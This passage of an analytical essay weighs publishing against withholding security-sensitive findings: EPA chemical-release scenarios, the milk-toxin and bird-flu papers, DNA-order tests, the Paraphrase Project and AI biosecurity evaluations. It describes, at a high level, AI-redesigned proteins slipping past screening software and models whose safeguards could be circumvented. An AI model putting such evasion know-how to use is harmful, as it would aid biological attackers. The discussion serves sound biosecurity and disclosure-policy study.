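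The government also planned an online lookup system. A person could enter the address of a home, school or workplace and learn whether a release from at least one site might reach it. The system wouldn't name the site but would explain how to identify it. Local emergency committees and fire departments could show residents the scenarios for their area, and companies could publish their own. About 1,000 sites had told the EPA that they had released theirs without restriction.

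Some critics complained that visitors could copy the scenarios by hand and post them online. The agencies answered that copying would be slow and that readers would trust the notes less than a government document. They also expected criminals to avoid a place that checked identification. The rule therefore mainly restricted anonymity and bulk access, and anyone willing to visit could still read the content. This was sensible because a neighbor can learn a lot from the entry for one plant, while an attacker choosing a target would want to compare thousands.

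But few people are that patient. The EPA had found that people asked local emergency committees for their paper records on hazardous chemicals about 3,500 times a year. There were about 3,200 committees, so each received roughly one request a year. Scorecard, a website where the group Environmental Defense ranked local polluters and explained the health effects of their chemicals, had about 600,000 page views a month. At that rate, it had about 2,000 page views for every request to a committee, though a page view takes much less effort and may mean much less.

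People do respond when someone brings them the information. In 1994, chemical companies and emergency planners in a West Virginia valley set up booths in a shopping center to explain their worst-case scenarios. According to the EPA, residents later formed groups that pressed the companies to discuss using less toxic substances, and others helped produce a kit for sheltering at home during a chemical emergency.

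The restrictions also discouraged officials whom Congress had meant to inform. The 1999 Act let state and local officials, including emergency planners and responders, see the scenarios and discuss them with the public. It punished only willful disclosure of the restricted documents. But the EPA found that many officials were unwilling to obtain the information or talk about it because they feared releasing something by accident.

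Capable attackers may have lost less. The EPA thought a motivated and skilled group could estimate the effects of a release fairly easily from public data, but most people would never try. The Justice Department thought the work would take significant effort and expertise. If the EPA was right, the restrictions only delayed skilled attackers but kept most neighbors from learning what a release could do.

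Several commenters argued that if the government made the scenarios hard to get, it should make up for the lost publicity by requiring companies to secure their sites, store less of the dangerous chemicals or switch to safer ones where feasible. The Department of Justice and EPA replied that their task under the Act was only to decide how to distribute information, and that they had no time to consider wider rules. The government thus weakened one incentive for safety without adding another.

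### Does publicity make plants safer?

The EPA's argument for publicity relied heavily on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record, first published by the agency in 1989, of the toxic chemicals that industrial sites release each year. Reported releases of chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell about 43 percent from 1988 to 1997, even though industrial production was growing.

To see whether publicity had contributed, EPA staff searched newspapers, magazines and trade journals for companies that reporters had repeatedly called the nation's worst polluters. They found seven, all of which had cut their releases from 1990 to 1996. Inland Steel cut the most, 95 percent, compared with about 5 percent for its industry, and 3M cut the least, 65 percent, compared with 51 percent for its industry. The staff also matched each of nine plants that had received bad press in their own states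 with a similar plant in the same region that hadn't. Releases fell at the plants in the news but not at the others.

Critics of the assessment attributed most of the decline to cost savings, technical factors and other air-pollution rules. They also objected that the EPA had compared large polluters with small ones. Some environmental groups had argued earlier that part of the decline reflected changes in how companies estimated their releases, not actual reductions. The EPA accepted that the decline had several causes and described its comparison as informal.

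The way the EPA selected companies is another problem. Reporters tend to notice a company when its figures are unusually bad, and such figures often improve the next year without outside pressure. The largest polluters may also have had the cheapest cuts available. The matched plants help rule out differences between industries and regions, but nine pairs are too few to rule out much else.

Routine pollution differs from accidents, so for closer evidence the EPA examined reported spills in Massachusetts, Connecticut, Virginia and New Jersey. Spills of hazardous substances from fixed sites fell 60 percent from their peak in 1992, while oil spills and transportation spills, which faced much less public disclosure, showed no clear trend. But measuring from a peak exaggerates a decline, and a federal safety standard for workers at chemical sites, also dating from 1992, may explain part of it.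 Accidents can also fall without this kind of publicity. According to the EPA, accidents at the most heavily regulated sites dropped from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while the worst-case scenarios remained available only in reading rooms.

More direct evidence comes from Delaware and Nevada, where some sites already followed state accident-prevention laws. The public could get the reports required by those laws only on request. When the federal rule was about to require public plans, a number of these sites switched chemicals or stored less to avoid filing. The EPA thought cost was an unlikely explanation because the federal and state requirements were similar and the sites had probably already paid for most of the work.

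Something similar happened at a wastewater plant that had voluntarily published its scenario. After a newspaper wrote about the danger in 1999, the plant's operators soon improved security and decided to replace its chlorine a year and a half earlier than planned. In these cases, the prospect of publicity led operators to remove some or all of the hazard. That protects people from attacks as well as accidents, so the two goals conflict less than the 1999 Act implied. But the security benefit comes only once the chemical is gone, and until then the same article can inform an attacker.

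Publicity probably made some companies act, especially those that reporters named. The evidence doesn't show how many accidents the EPA would have prevented by posting all the scenarios, and most of it comes from an agency that had wanted to post them.

### The dispute from 2017 to 2026

The government has since changed its mind several times about how much to tell the public. As EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts, a 2017 rule added disclosure requirements, but most of its key provisions never took effect. A 2019 rule withdrew or changed some of them, and a 2024 rule restored many.

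The 2017 version would have made companies give information about their chemical hazards to anyone who asked, within 45 days. In 2019 the EPA decided it had given security too little weight. The 2024 version limited the right to people who lived, worked or spent significant time within six miles of a site, because about 90 percent of the worst-case toxic releases would stay within that distance. The EPA also opened a website, the Public Data Tool, with most of the information in the plans, but not the scenarios or other restricted data. By then the argument was mostly about less sensitive facts, such as which chemicals a site held and what accidents had happened there.

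In January 2025, a coalition of industry groups asked the government to shut the tool down, and the EPA took it offline that April, according to *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026). Chernila and Pacenza wrote for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that campaigns for public access to environmental information.

In February 2026, the EPA proposed to end the companies' duty to answer requests and to bring the tool back in a reduced form. It would have no map, and people could search it only by county or by the name of a site. Each entry would list the site's chemicals, safety data sheets, past accidents, emergency contacts and scheduled exercises. The worst-case scenarios would remain in the reading rooms. (The proposal says that a visitor may see ten sites a year from anywhere in the country, although the rule of 2000 set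 the limit at ten a month.)

The proposal acknowledges that the EPA knows of no new data linking public access to certain sensitive information with more crime or deliberate releases. It also mentions a database of deliberate acts against chemical sites, which contains no terrorist attack on a processing site in North America since the 1970s. The absence of attacks is limited evidence for publication, because the most dangerous information was never freely available online as a complete set. But the case for withholding that information still depends on reasoning about what attackers might do, as it did in 2000.

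Bean and Kolodny (2026), in *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk*, want the EPA to drop the tool altogether. Both worked on security at the Department of Homeland Security. They argue that a searchable federal database would save attackers research, and that AI and automated data collection have made such a database more dangerous since 2000. The second point is a good reason to doubt that removing a map provides much protection. They overstate what the tool would contain when they say it would include the number of people exposed, which isn't among the items in the EPA's proposal. They would still let communities know the names of chemicals at nearby sites, whom to contact, and how to shelter or evacuate.

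They also point out that the government's main program for protecting chemical sites from terrorists lapsed in July 2023. They see this as a reason to publish less, because the sites may be easier to attack. It could equally be a reason to publish more, because a company that no longer has to pass security inspections may have little reason to improve unless the public demands it.

Chernila and Pacenza argue that if a release is serious enough to attract terrorists, it is serious enough for people nearby to know about it. This is a persuasive argument that neighbors have a claim to the information, but it doesn't settle what form the information should take. The EPA estimated that the duty to answer requests would cost companies $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza calculate is only $1,112 for each of 11,510 sites.

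Chernila and Pacenza's most serious charge is that the tool's removal left neighbors and first responders without essential information during an explosion at a Texas refinery in March 2026. Neighbors plausibly had nowhere to look at short notice, because nobody can visit a reading room during a fire. The claim about responders is less certain, because officials have legal access to the plans through other channels, and Chernila and Pacenza don't show that anyone at the refinery made a worse decision because the website was down.

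However, about a third of local emergency committees may be inactive. The EPA's proposal cites a 2023 survey that found 2,554 active committees and 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown. A resident or firefighter who follows the official advice to ask the local committee may therefore get no answer.

As of August 2026, the EPA had closed the comment period but had not issued a final rule. The law firm Spencer Fane expected one later in the year, according to its summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

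### Who counts as a defender?

Much of the disagreement in both cases came from different ideas of who the defenders were. Friedman thought mainly of utilities, which the government could brief in private. In 2000, the EPA also counted a plant's neighbors, local officials, journalists and citizens' groups as defenders, and private briefings could never reach them all.

The table sets out what each group can do and the least detail that would let them do it.

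| Defender | What they can do | What they need to know | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Protect critical substations | Which of their own sites matter most | Closed briefings in 2013 |
| Plant owners | Store less of a chemical or replace it | Their own scenario, and how similar plants reduce the danger | Their own analysis, with less public pressure to act on it |
| Firefighters and emergency planners | Train, equip themselves and plan evacuations | Which chemicals are nearby and how far a release could spread | Legal access that many officials were afraid to use |
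| Neighbors | Learn how to shelter, and press the plant to change | Whether a release could reach them, from which plant, and what to do | An address lookup and a trip to a reading room |
| Voters | Demand stricter rules or more spending | How large the danger is, whether it is falling, and how sure anyone is | A leaked number about the grid, and little about chemical plants without a search |

Most security planning puts owners first because they control the equipment. But owners may spend too little on protection, as Shapiro and Siegel argued, and neighbors can supply some of the pressure to spend more. Neighbors can also protect themselves without the owner's help. A family that knows how to shelter is safer in a chemical release, whether it is accidental or deliberate. The EPA's 2026 proposal cites a recent research review, which found that education before an emergency improved people's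 knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training produced more engagement.

Firefighters need more detail than neighbors do, and they need it before an emergency. They are also easy to identify, so a government can give them the full scenario without publishing it. The experience after 1999 suggests that a rule giving officials access must also make clear what they are free to say, because they may prefer not to know if they believe a careless remark could bring a criminal charge.

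Voters need the least detail about any particular site. A government could publish each year the number of people within reach of a worst-case release, nationally or by state, without identifying a plant. It could also publish the assumptions behind a study of the grid without naming a substation. In 2014 the public learned how many substations an attack might require, but not that the estimate assumed every safety system would fail. The assumptions would have given people a better idea of how much to worry, and probably would have helped an attacker less than the number did.

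## What happened when biological vulnerability findings were published?

A regulator that commissions a study of the power grid can keep it confidential, but biologists usually write up their work for journals, so arguments about their findings tend to begin shortly before publication. The table compares five well-known cases, four from biology and one from drug chemistry.

| Case | What researchers tested | What they published | Who decided | What followed |
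|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk supply, 2005 | A mathematical model of an attack | The whole analysis, about five weeks late | The National Academy of Sciences, against the government's wishes | Worldwide news coverage |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Whether an altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets | Both papers, after revision | The journals, with government advice | A year's pause in research and new funding rules |
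| Drug discovery, 2022 | Whether a drug-design model would propose toxic molecules | The result, without the molecules | The researchers and the journal | Wide use as a warning about AI |
| DNA orders, 2023 | Whether suppliers would ship suspicious orders | The failure rate and a general account | The researchers, who ran the test under FBI supervision | More tests of suppliers |
| Paraphrase Project, 2023–25 | Whether screening software would catch AI-redesigned proteins | The main results, with sensitive data under tiered access | The researchers and the journal, after consulting officials and specialists | Software updates before publication |

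### The milk supply

Lawrence Wein, who also helped find the weakness in US-VISIT, worked with Yifan Liu at Stanford University to model what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into the US milk supply. They recommended improving pasteurization, making voluntary safety guidelines mandatory, and testing all milk before delivery, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) estimated that removing the threat would cost about a cent per half-gallon.

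The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on May 25, 2005. Officials at the US health department wanted the data withheld, and one of them, Assistant Secretary Stewart Simonson, wrote to the academy that the work could be a "roadmap for terrorists." The academy talked with officials for several weeks, then published the paper without substantive changes, as Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online*.

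Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial. Fox News quoted his argument that anyone with web access could already find any information in the paper that might be useful to a terrorist. The department disagreed but couldn't block unclassified data. Its spokesman complained that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*. That is a fair point about incentives, but fear of a backlash can also lead officials to withhold too much.

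Alberts's argument was incomplete because a model can help an attacker even when every fact in it is public. But some critics doubted that this model would help anyone. The Federation of American Scientists denied that it was a roadmap and thought it rested on "a thin supposition regarding what terrorists can do." In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Milton Leitenberg, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, offered evidence against several of the model's assumptions, including how easily terrorists could get the toxin. If Leitenberg was right, the paper was less useful to attackers than the government feared, but it also misled defenders by exaggerating the danger.

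Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association made a similar complaint in the same volume. The Food and Drug Administration had raised the threat with dairy companies in 2002. Government scientists had studied it as early as the 1950s and concluded that pasteurization made it negligible, and newer research supported that conclusion. Wein had relied on research into other foods. Detlefsen conceded that neither milk study was public, so Wein could hardly have cited them. Secrecy had therefore helped produce the error the industry objected to, and it also made that error hard to correct in public.

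The story ran in more than 500 newspapers. Detlefsen worried that it would scare people away from milk and give ideas to copycats, including disturbed people with no link to terrorism. He wanted a vetting system that could stop such papers. Dairy companies improved their security, for example by sealing tankers so that any tampering would show, but that work grew out of a government analysis soon after September 11, 2001, so the paper can't be credited with it. Alberts had hoped that publicity would help officials persuade every processor to adopt the better pasteurization methods. Someone would have to compare compliance before and after June 2005 to tell whether it did.

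### Bird flu and the failure of redaction

In 2011, two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely spreads between people but kills many of those it infects. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. Both teams had found that an altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

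Nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread this way among mammals, so health officials learned from the result that a pandemic was possible. The result could also help someone else make such a virus. Ehrlich (2014) recounts in *H5N1* that the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and raised the alarm. The health department then asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel the government had set up in 2004.

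In December 2011, all 23 members voted for redaction. The journals would print the general conclusions, and only people who needed the remaining details for their work would receive them. The journals agreed, although no law required them to (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). As a condition, *Science* asked the government for a written plan to give the missing details to every responsible scientist who requested them. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

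No workable plan emerged. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take on the job. CTV News also reported that withholding information for security reasons brought it under export controls, which would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. Those controls assume a transfer to a particular recipient, as the early history of "dual use" showed, so a scientist could publish the details of an experiment but could not share them with only a short list of foreign health officials.

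The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the majority and minority disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority didn't think the mutations in the paper produced a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority did, and thought someone could misuse the paper soon. They also disagreed about how much the paper would help defenders. The majority expected it to improve bird flu monitoring worldwide and feared that redaction would damage international cooperation. The minority replied that existing monitoring was too weak to catch such a virus before it spread, and that too much attention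 to laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones in nature.

These are the right questions, but the vote is weak evidence that publication was safe. One member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to stand by redaction, according to CTV News. Some of the 12 may have voted for publication because the alternative they wanted didn't exist. The majority also advised against adding any information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

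Even then, US approval alone was not enough to get Fouchier's paper published. The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, endorsed publication in April. But CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later.

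The dispute changed policy. On the first day of the March meeting, the US government issued rules that required agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In February 2013 it added a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments like these, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Releases Framework for Funding H5N1 Research* (2013). Both measures moved the decision earlier. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, coauthors, colleagues and reviewers may all have copies. Ehrlich thought officials should have spotted the danger when Fouchier and Kawaoka designed their studies. She also blamed the closed review for leaks, false reports and ill-informed commentary, which the board couldn't correct without breaking confidentiality.

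Publishing a method can cause accidents as well as attacks. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the board's secondary worry that other laboratories would try to repeat the experiments and let the virus escape. An escape from a well-meaning laboratory with poor safety equipment could be as dangerous as a terrorist attack.

### Two tests that produced alarming numbers

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported that a model they normally used to look for medicines had generated about 40,000 toxic candidate molecules in less than six hours. They described the exercise in general terms but did not publish the list of molecules.

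The figure counts computer predictions. Nobody made the molecules to check how many could be made, or how many were as toxic as the model predicted. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed abilities that could make biological AI dangerous and judged that researchers had fully demonstrated only one of their examples. It was not the design of more toxic molecules, which they described as something researchers had explored on computers.

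The researchers withheld the molecules to avoid a data hazard, but publication still created an idea hazard because readers learned that an ordinary drug-design tool could design them. The benefit of the warning was also diffuse. Many groups had similar tools, so no single company could fix the weakness, and the researchers had nobody to tell before publishing.

It was more obvious who could use the DNA-order test's findings to prevent harm. Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which are supposed to check whether an order is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason for it. In late 2023, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working under FBI supervision, placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers for fragments of a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) reports that the customer was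 an organization that did no laboratory work and the delivery address had no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the fragments. Only one noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety.

Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, publicized the failure and argued in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the benefits of biotechnology were "profoundly vulnerable to misuse." According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team concluded that nearly all the screening in use that October had failed to reject "lightly disguised orders." Fragments are not a virus, and a buyer would need considerable laboratory skill to use them, but suppliers are one of the few places where a defender can stop someone who has that skill.

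The failure rate gave legislators a reason to act, and an attacker could learn from it only that an order would probably succeed. The names of the suppliers that shipped the orders, or a full account of the disguise, would have been more useful to an attacker. The rate alone is fairly safe to publish if someone privately tells each supplier how it did.

A test of the software alone would not have revealed the problem. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues sent screening-tool developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous, and every tool detected more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The sequences were standard, so the task was easier than the MIT test. A company with good software can also still ship a suspicious order if nobody follows up on an alert or asks who the customer is.

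Later testers took the same approach with more preparation. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a program for 2024 and 2025 that varied the customers and the riskiness of the sequences. Suppliers, police and security agencies helped plan it. Publicity alone had not closed the gap. Staff at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later ordered a short fragment of another dangerous virus and received it at a shared office without being asked any questions.

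### The Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project tested the software that suppliers use to check orders for sequences that resemble known hazards. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different, although it may still do the same thing. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted to know whether the software would recognize the redesigned versions.

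Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, ran a first test with the biochemist David Baker while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They redesigned one toxin on a computer and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies for checking. The Tech (2025) reported that almost all the potentially harmful sequences passed. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, held up their paper and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

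They followed the advice and borrowed a procedure from software security. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that they treated the weakness as a zero-day and first told the people who could repair it. They worked confidentially for ten months with suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to develop better tests and write updates for the software. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists contributors from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell DNA, and from RTX BBN, Battelle and Aclid, which work on screening.

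Under the timing model, private notice looks like a good choice here. If outsiders would have found the weakness at a rate of 0.5 per year, the high figure from the earlier examples, ten months of secret repair would have left the screening exposed for about eight weeks on average. Publishing in October 2023 would have been better only if the companies could have finished the repair in less than eight weeks. The real rate is unknown but may have been high, because the researchers used open-source design software that anyone could download.

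In the full test, which was much larger than the first, the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned versions. Results varied widely between tools, and the worst missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins.

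Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants that seemed more likely to keep working. This is a large improvement, and none of the other four cases produced a comparable measurement. The figure doesn't cover all 76,000 variants, because many of them probably wouldn't work and missing those does little harm. The team made no proteins, so it used computer predictions to choose which variants to count. If those predictions were poor, the true detection rate for dangerous variants could be higher or lower.

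An average can also hide a weak tool. Four tools would average 97 percent if three caught everything and the fourth missed 12 percent. A supplier needs to know how its own tool did, and a government should care most about the worst tool in wide use.

The result also reflects the AI tools of the time. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected it to be harder to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. Software that looks for resemblances to known hazards has little to compare such proteins with.

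James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a coauthor of the paper, told reporters that an order for a worrying protein is "an incredibly rare thing" and that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious ones. Diggans is well placed to know what Twist's screening flags, but a supplier can't count the orders its software misses, and the project had just shown that the software could miss many.

### Who may see the withheld data

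*Science* published the paper on October 2, 2025, more than a year after the ten months of joint work would have ended. Before publication, the team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts what the paper should contain. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that other researchers could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold more.

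The team settled on tiered access, sorting its data and code by how dangerous they could be, from low-risk summaries up to the complete software used in the tests. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive parts. Researchers who want them must give their name, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and to hand it to another organization if IBBIS closes. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the program running. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

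This scheme is close to what the advisory board wanted in 2012, when nobody would agree to decide who could see the missing details of the bird-flu papers. This time the researchers found an organization to do it and paid for the work themselves. Horvitz doesn't explain how the scheme deals with the export laws that stood in the way before. Those laws may matter less here because the data concern software tests and not a live virus, but they could still affect applicants abroad.

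One of IBBIS's staff, Tessa Alexanian, is the paper's second author, and IBBIS's endowment came from the project whose data it guards. These ties don't make its committee unfair, but a critic who wants to use the data to show that the 97 percent figure is wrong has to apply to an organization with a stake in the paper. Letting applicants appeal to someone else, or publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them, would help address that concern.

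The restrictions mainly hold back less skilled attackers, as Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" implies. A skilled biologist with the open-source tools could redo much of the work after learning from the paper that it is possible. Withholding the code therefore only delays skilled attackers, though the delay could help the updates reach more suppliers.

Horvitz writes that companies have adopted the updates globally, but he gives no count of suppliers, so it is harder to establish how far the updates have spread. An update to a screening tool reaches every company that uses the tool, much as a carrier could protect Fiat Chrysler's cars by changing its own network, but it doesn't help suppliers that use a different tool or don't screen at all. Microsoft has since cited the project in support of tighter controls on DNA synthesis, according to ChannelLife, so the company apparently doesn't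 consider the updates sufficient.

There also seem to be no public figures on how many researchers have applied to IBBIS or how many it has turned away. Even so, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access to the AI tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses their proposal alongside a similar one for biological data. Anyone adopting these proposals would benefit from knowing whether legitimate scientists got access through IBBIS quickly or gave up.

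### What the cases can prove

Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of these five publications, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Even if the milk paper had raised the chance of such an attack to a disastrous 5 percent a year, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no attack in the 21 years since.

Smaller risks are even harder to detect. In the rough calculation for chemical plants, an added annual risk of one in 500 favored secrecy, and one in 5,000 favored publication. The chance of 21 years without an attack is 96 percent at the higher risk and 99.6 percent at the lower, so a record without attacks is almost equally consistent with both.

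An attack after publication would not settle whether the publication helped the attacker, who may have learned the same thing elsewhere. Lists of past attacks are also unreliable. Brainard and Hunter (2016), in *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies*, searched for incidents from 1946 to mid-2015 and noted that earlier inventories had not always checked whether the reports were valid. Leitenberg had also complained that historical reviews of agricultural terrorism inflated the number of real attacks.

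Brainard and Hunter found that opportunity, especially access to a dangerous substance, was the key to most attacks that people carried out. The history of bioterrorism fits this finding. Holtcamp cites researchers who want more attention paid to low-tech threats. They point out that the only known biological attack by a terrorist group in the United States was a crude contamination of restaurant food in 1984, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. A Japanese cult with greater ambitions failed to obtain and spread the agents it wanted.

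If access to materials has been the main obstacle for attackers, the DNA-order finding was potentially more dangerous than the milk model, although the milk model caused more controversy. The DNA-order test checked whether someone could buy the material, while the milk paper described what would happen if terrorists already had the toxin. But past attackers are an imperfect guide to future ones, who will have better tools and AI models to advise them.

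The five cases are also a poor sample. They are famous because somebody objected or the researchers sought publicity, and neither happens with most sensitive work. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats the bird-flu papers as exceptional in a field where reviewers seldom call anything dangerous. In a survey Holtcamp describes, only 7.7 percent of the 155 life-science journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 percent, about nine journals, had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years.

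That could mean that such papers are rare or that editors don't recognize them. One editor in the survey had handled some without having heard the term "dual use." Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for such papers directly on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. A keyword search narrowed 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 to 2,361. An AI model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these and flagged 232. If it had flagged the same share of the remaining 1,361, the total would have been about 1 percent of all the papers.

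A flag means only that a paper touches on a sensitive topic. When the model scored the same papers three times, its scores on nine of the 17 criteria varied too much to support even tentative conclusions. In one study that Holtcamp describes, human reviewers first flagged 1.6 percent of 734 research registrations, then decided on closer inspection that none of the work could readily cause public harm.

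Reviewers can also miss research that later contributes to harm. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop a defoliant for the Vietnam War, and it has harmed people's health ever since. Holtcamp doubts that a dual-use review would have flagged the thesis, because Galston didn't discuss military tactics in it.

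The benefits of publication are no better documented than the harms. The Institute for Progress describes an earlier incident in which people easily obtained worrying DNA. Official recommendations followed the next year, and in 2009 suppliers formed a consortium to coordinate their screening. The institute says only that the incident "may have contributed" to these steps, since specialists were already discussing the problem. The bird-flu papers led to new rules about funding, but the board's majority had expected better monitoring. Crediting the papers with that improvement would require evidence that health officials caught a dangerous change in the virus sooner because they knew from the papers what to look for.

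The Paraphrase Project comes closest to documenting a benefit, because its researchers measured detection before and after the updates. But the benefit came from telling the software makers privately, and the updates were in place before the paper appeared. The case is therefore good evidence for coordinated disclosure but much weaker evidence for publication. Publication itself would have helped only if it reached suppliers that the private effort missed, or if scientists used the data to find the remaining gaps.

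## What do AI developers disclose about tests for chemical and biological danger?

AI developers usually publish the results of their safety tests in a system card or model report, a long document released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, has sections on the model's biological and chemical capabilities and on how people might misuse them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated the model High for these capabilities, one level below Critical.

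That rating is public, but developers publish much less of the evidence behind it, because a test question, a model's answer or a way around a safeguard could help an attacker. Developers have to decide who sees the rest, as the Paraphrase Project's researchers did, but developers are also trying to sell the product they tested.

### What the tests measure

Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and many countries make it a crime to develop them, so testers can't ask volunteers to build one with a model's help. They use proxy tasks instead, as in the laboratory trial with 153 beginners. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a newer example, in which Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a way to check its own results. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory, and nobody guided the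 model once a run had started. OpenAI wrote that it had no threshold yet for how much help would be concerning.

The closer a proxy is to the dangerous task, the more its results reveal about the danger and the more sensitive its questions become. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review by an organization that studies trends in AI, compared three common benchmarks. Many questions in one of them resembled a science quiz. In another, models had to find errors that its makers had inserted into published procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI found the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative. In it, models have to work out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. This task is closer to the help a struggling attacker would want, so there is more reason to guard the test's questions and answers.

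Tests also differ in what they examine. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project outline from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes tests of an underlying model, of a complete system, of its safeguards, and of how access to AI changes what people can do. A model may score high on a test of virus knowledge but refuse to share that knowledge, so the score is weak evidence of what the public can get from the product. A perfect refusal rate also doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

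Some secrecy serves more to keep a test valid than to protect the public. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. If the results had been online, the model might have seen the answers in training. Developers could also train a model on a published test, as described earlier, so evaluators often keep some questions private even when they are harmless.

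### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is the industry's own proposal for sorting this information. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, drew up the tiers in 2025 after discussions with experts. The main rule is that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

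| Who sees it | What they normally see | What may move to another tier, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, background of any participants, results on public benchmarks, and limitations | The models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, and main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of the results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
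| Only those responsible for the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies | Training data that improves a model's biology scores, and private test sets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what help they would need from AI. Enhancements are elicitation techniques, such as extra tools or training.

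The Forum found less agreement about enhancements than about most other items. Many experts wanted testers to publish them, since a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers made little effort. Others worried that publishing them could teach attackers how to get more out of a model. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours that testers spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. Readers can get some idea of the effort from the hours, while an attacker would learn almost nothing about how to repeat it.

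The Forum would allow wider disclosure of a weakness once the developer has repaired it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Before then, evaluators could tell a trusted network that a model has an exploitable weakness, without naming the model or explaining how to exploit it.

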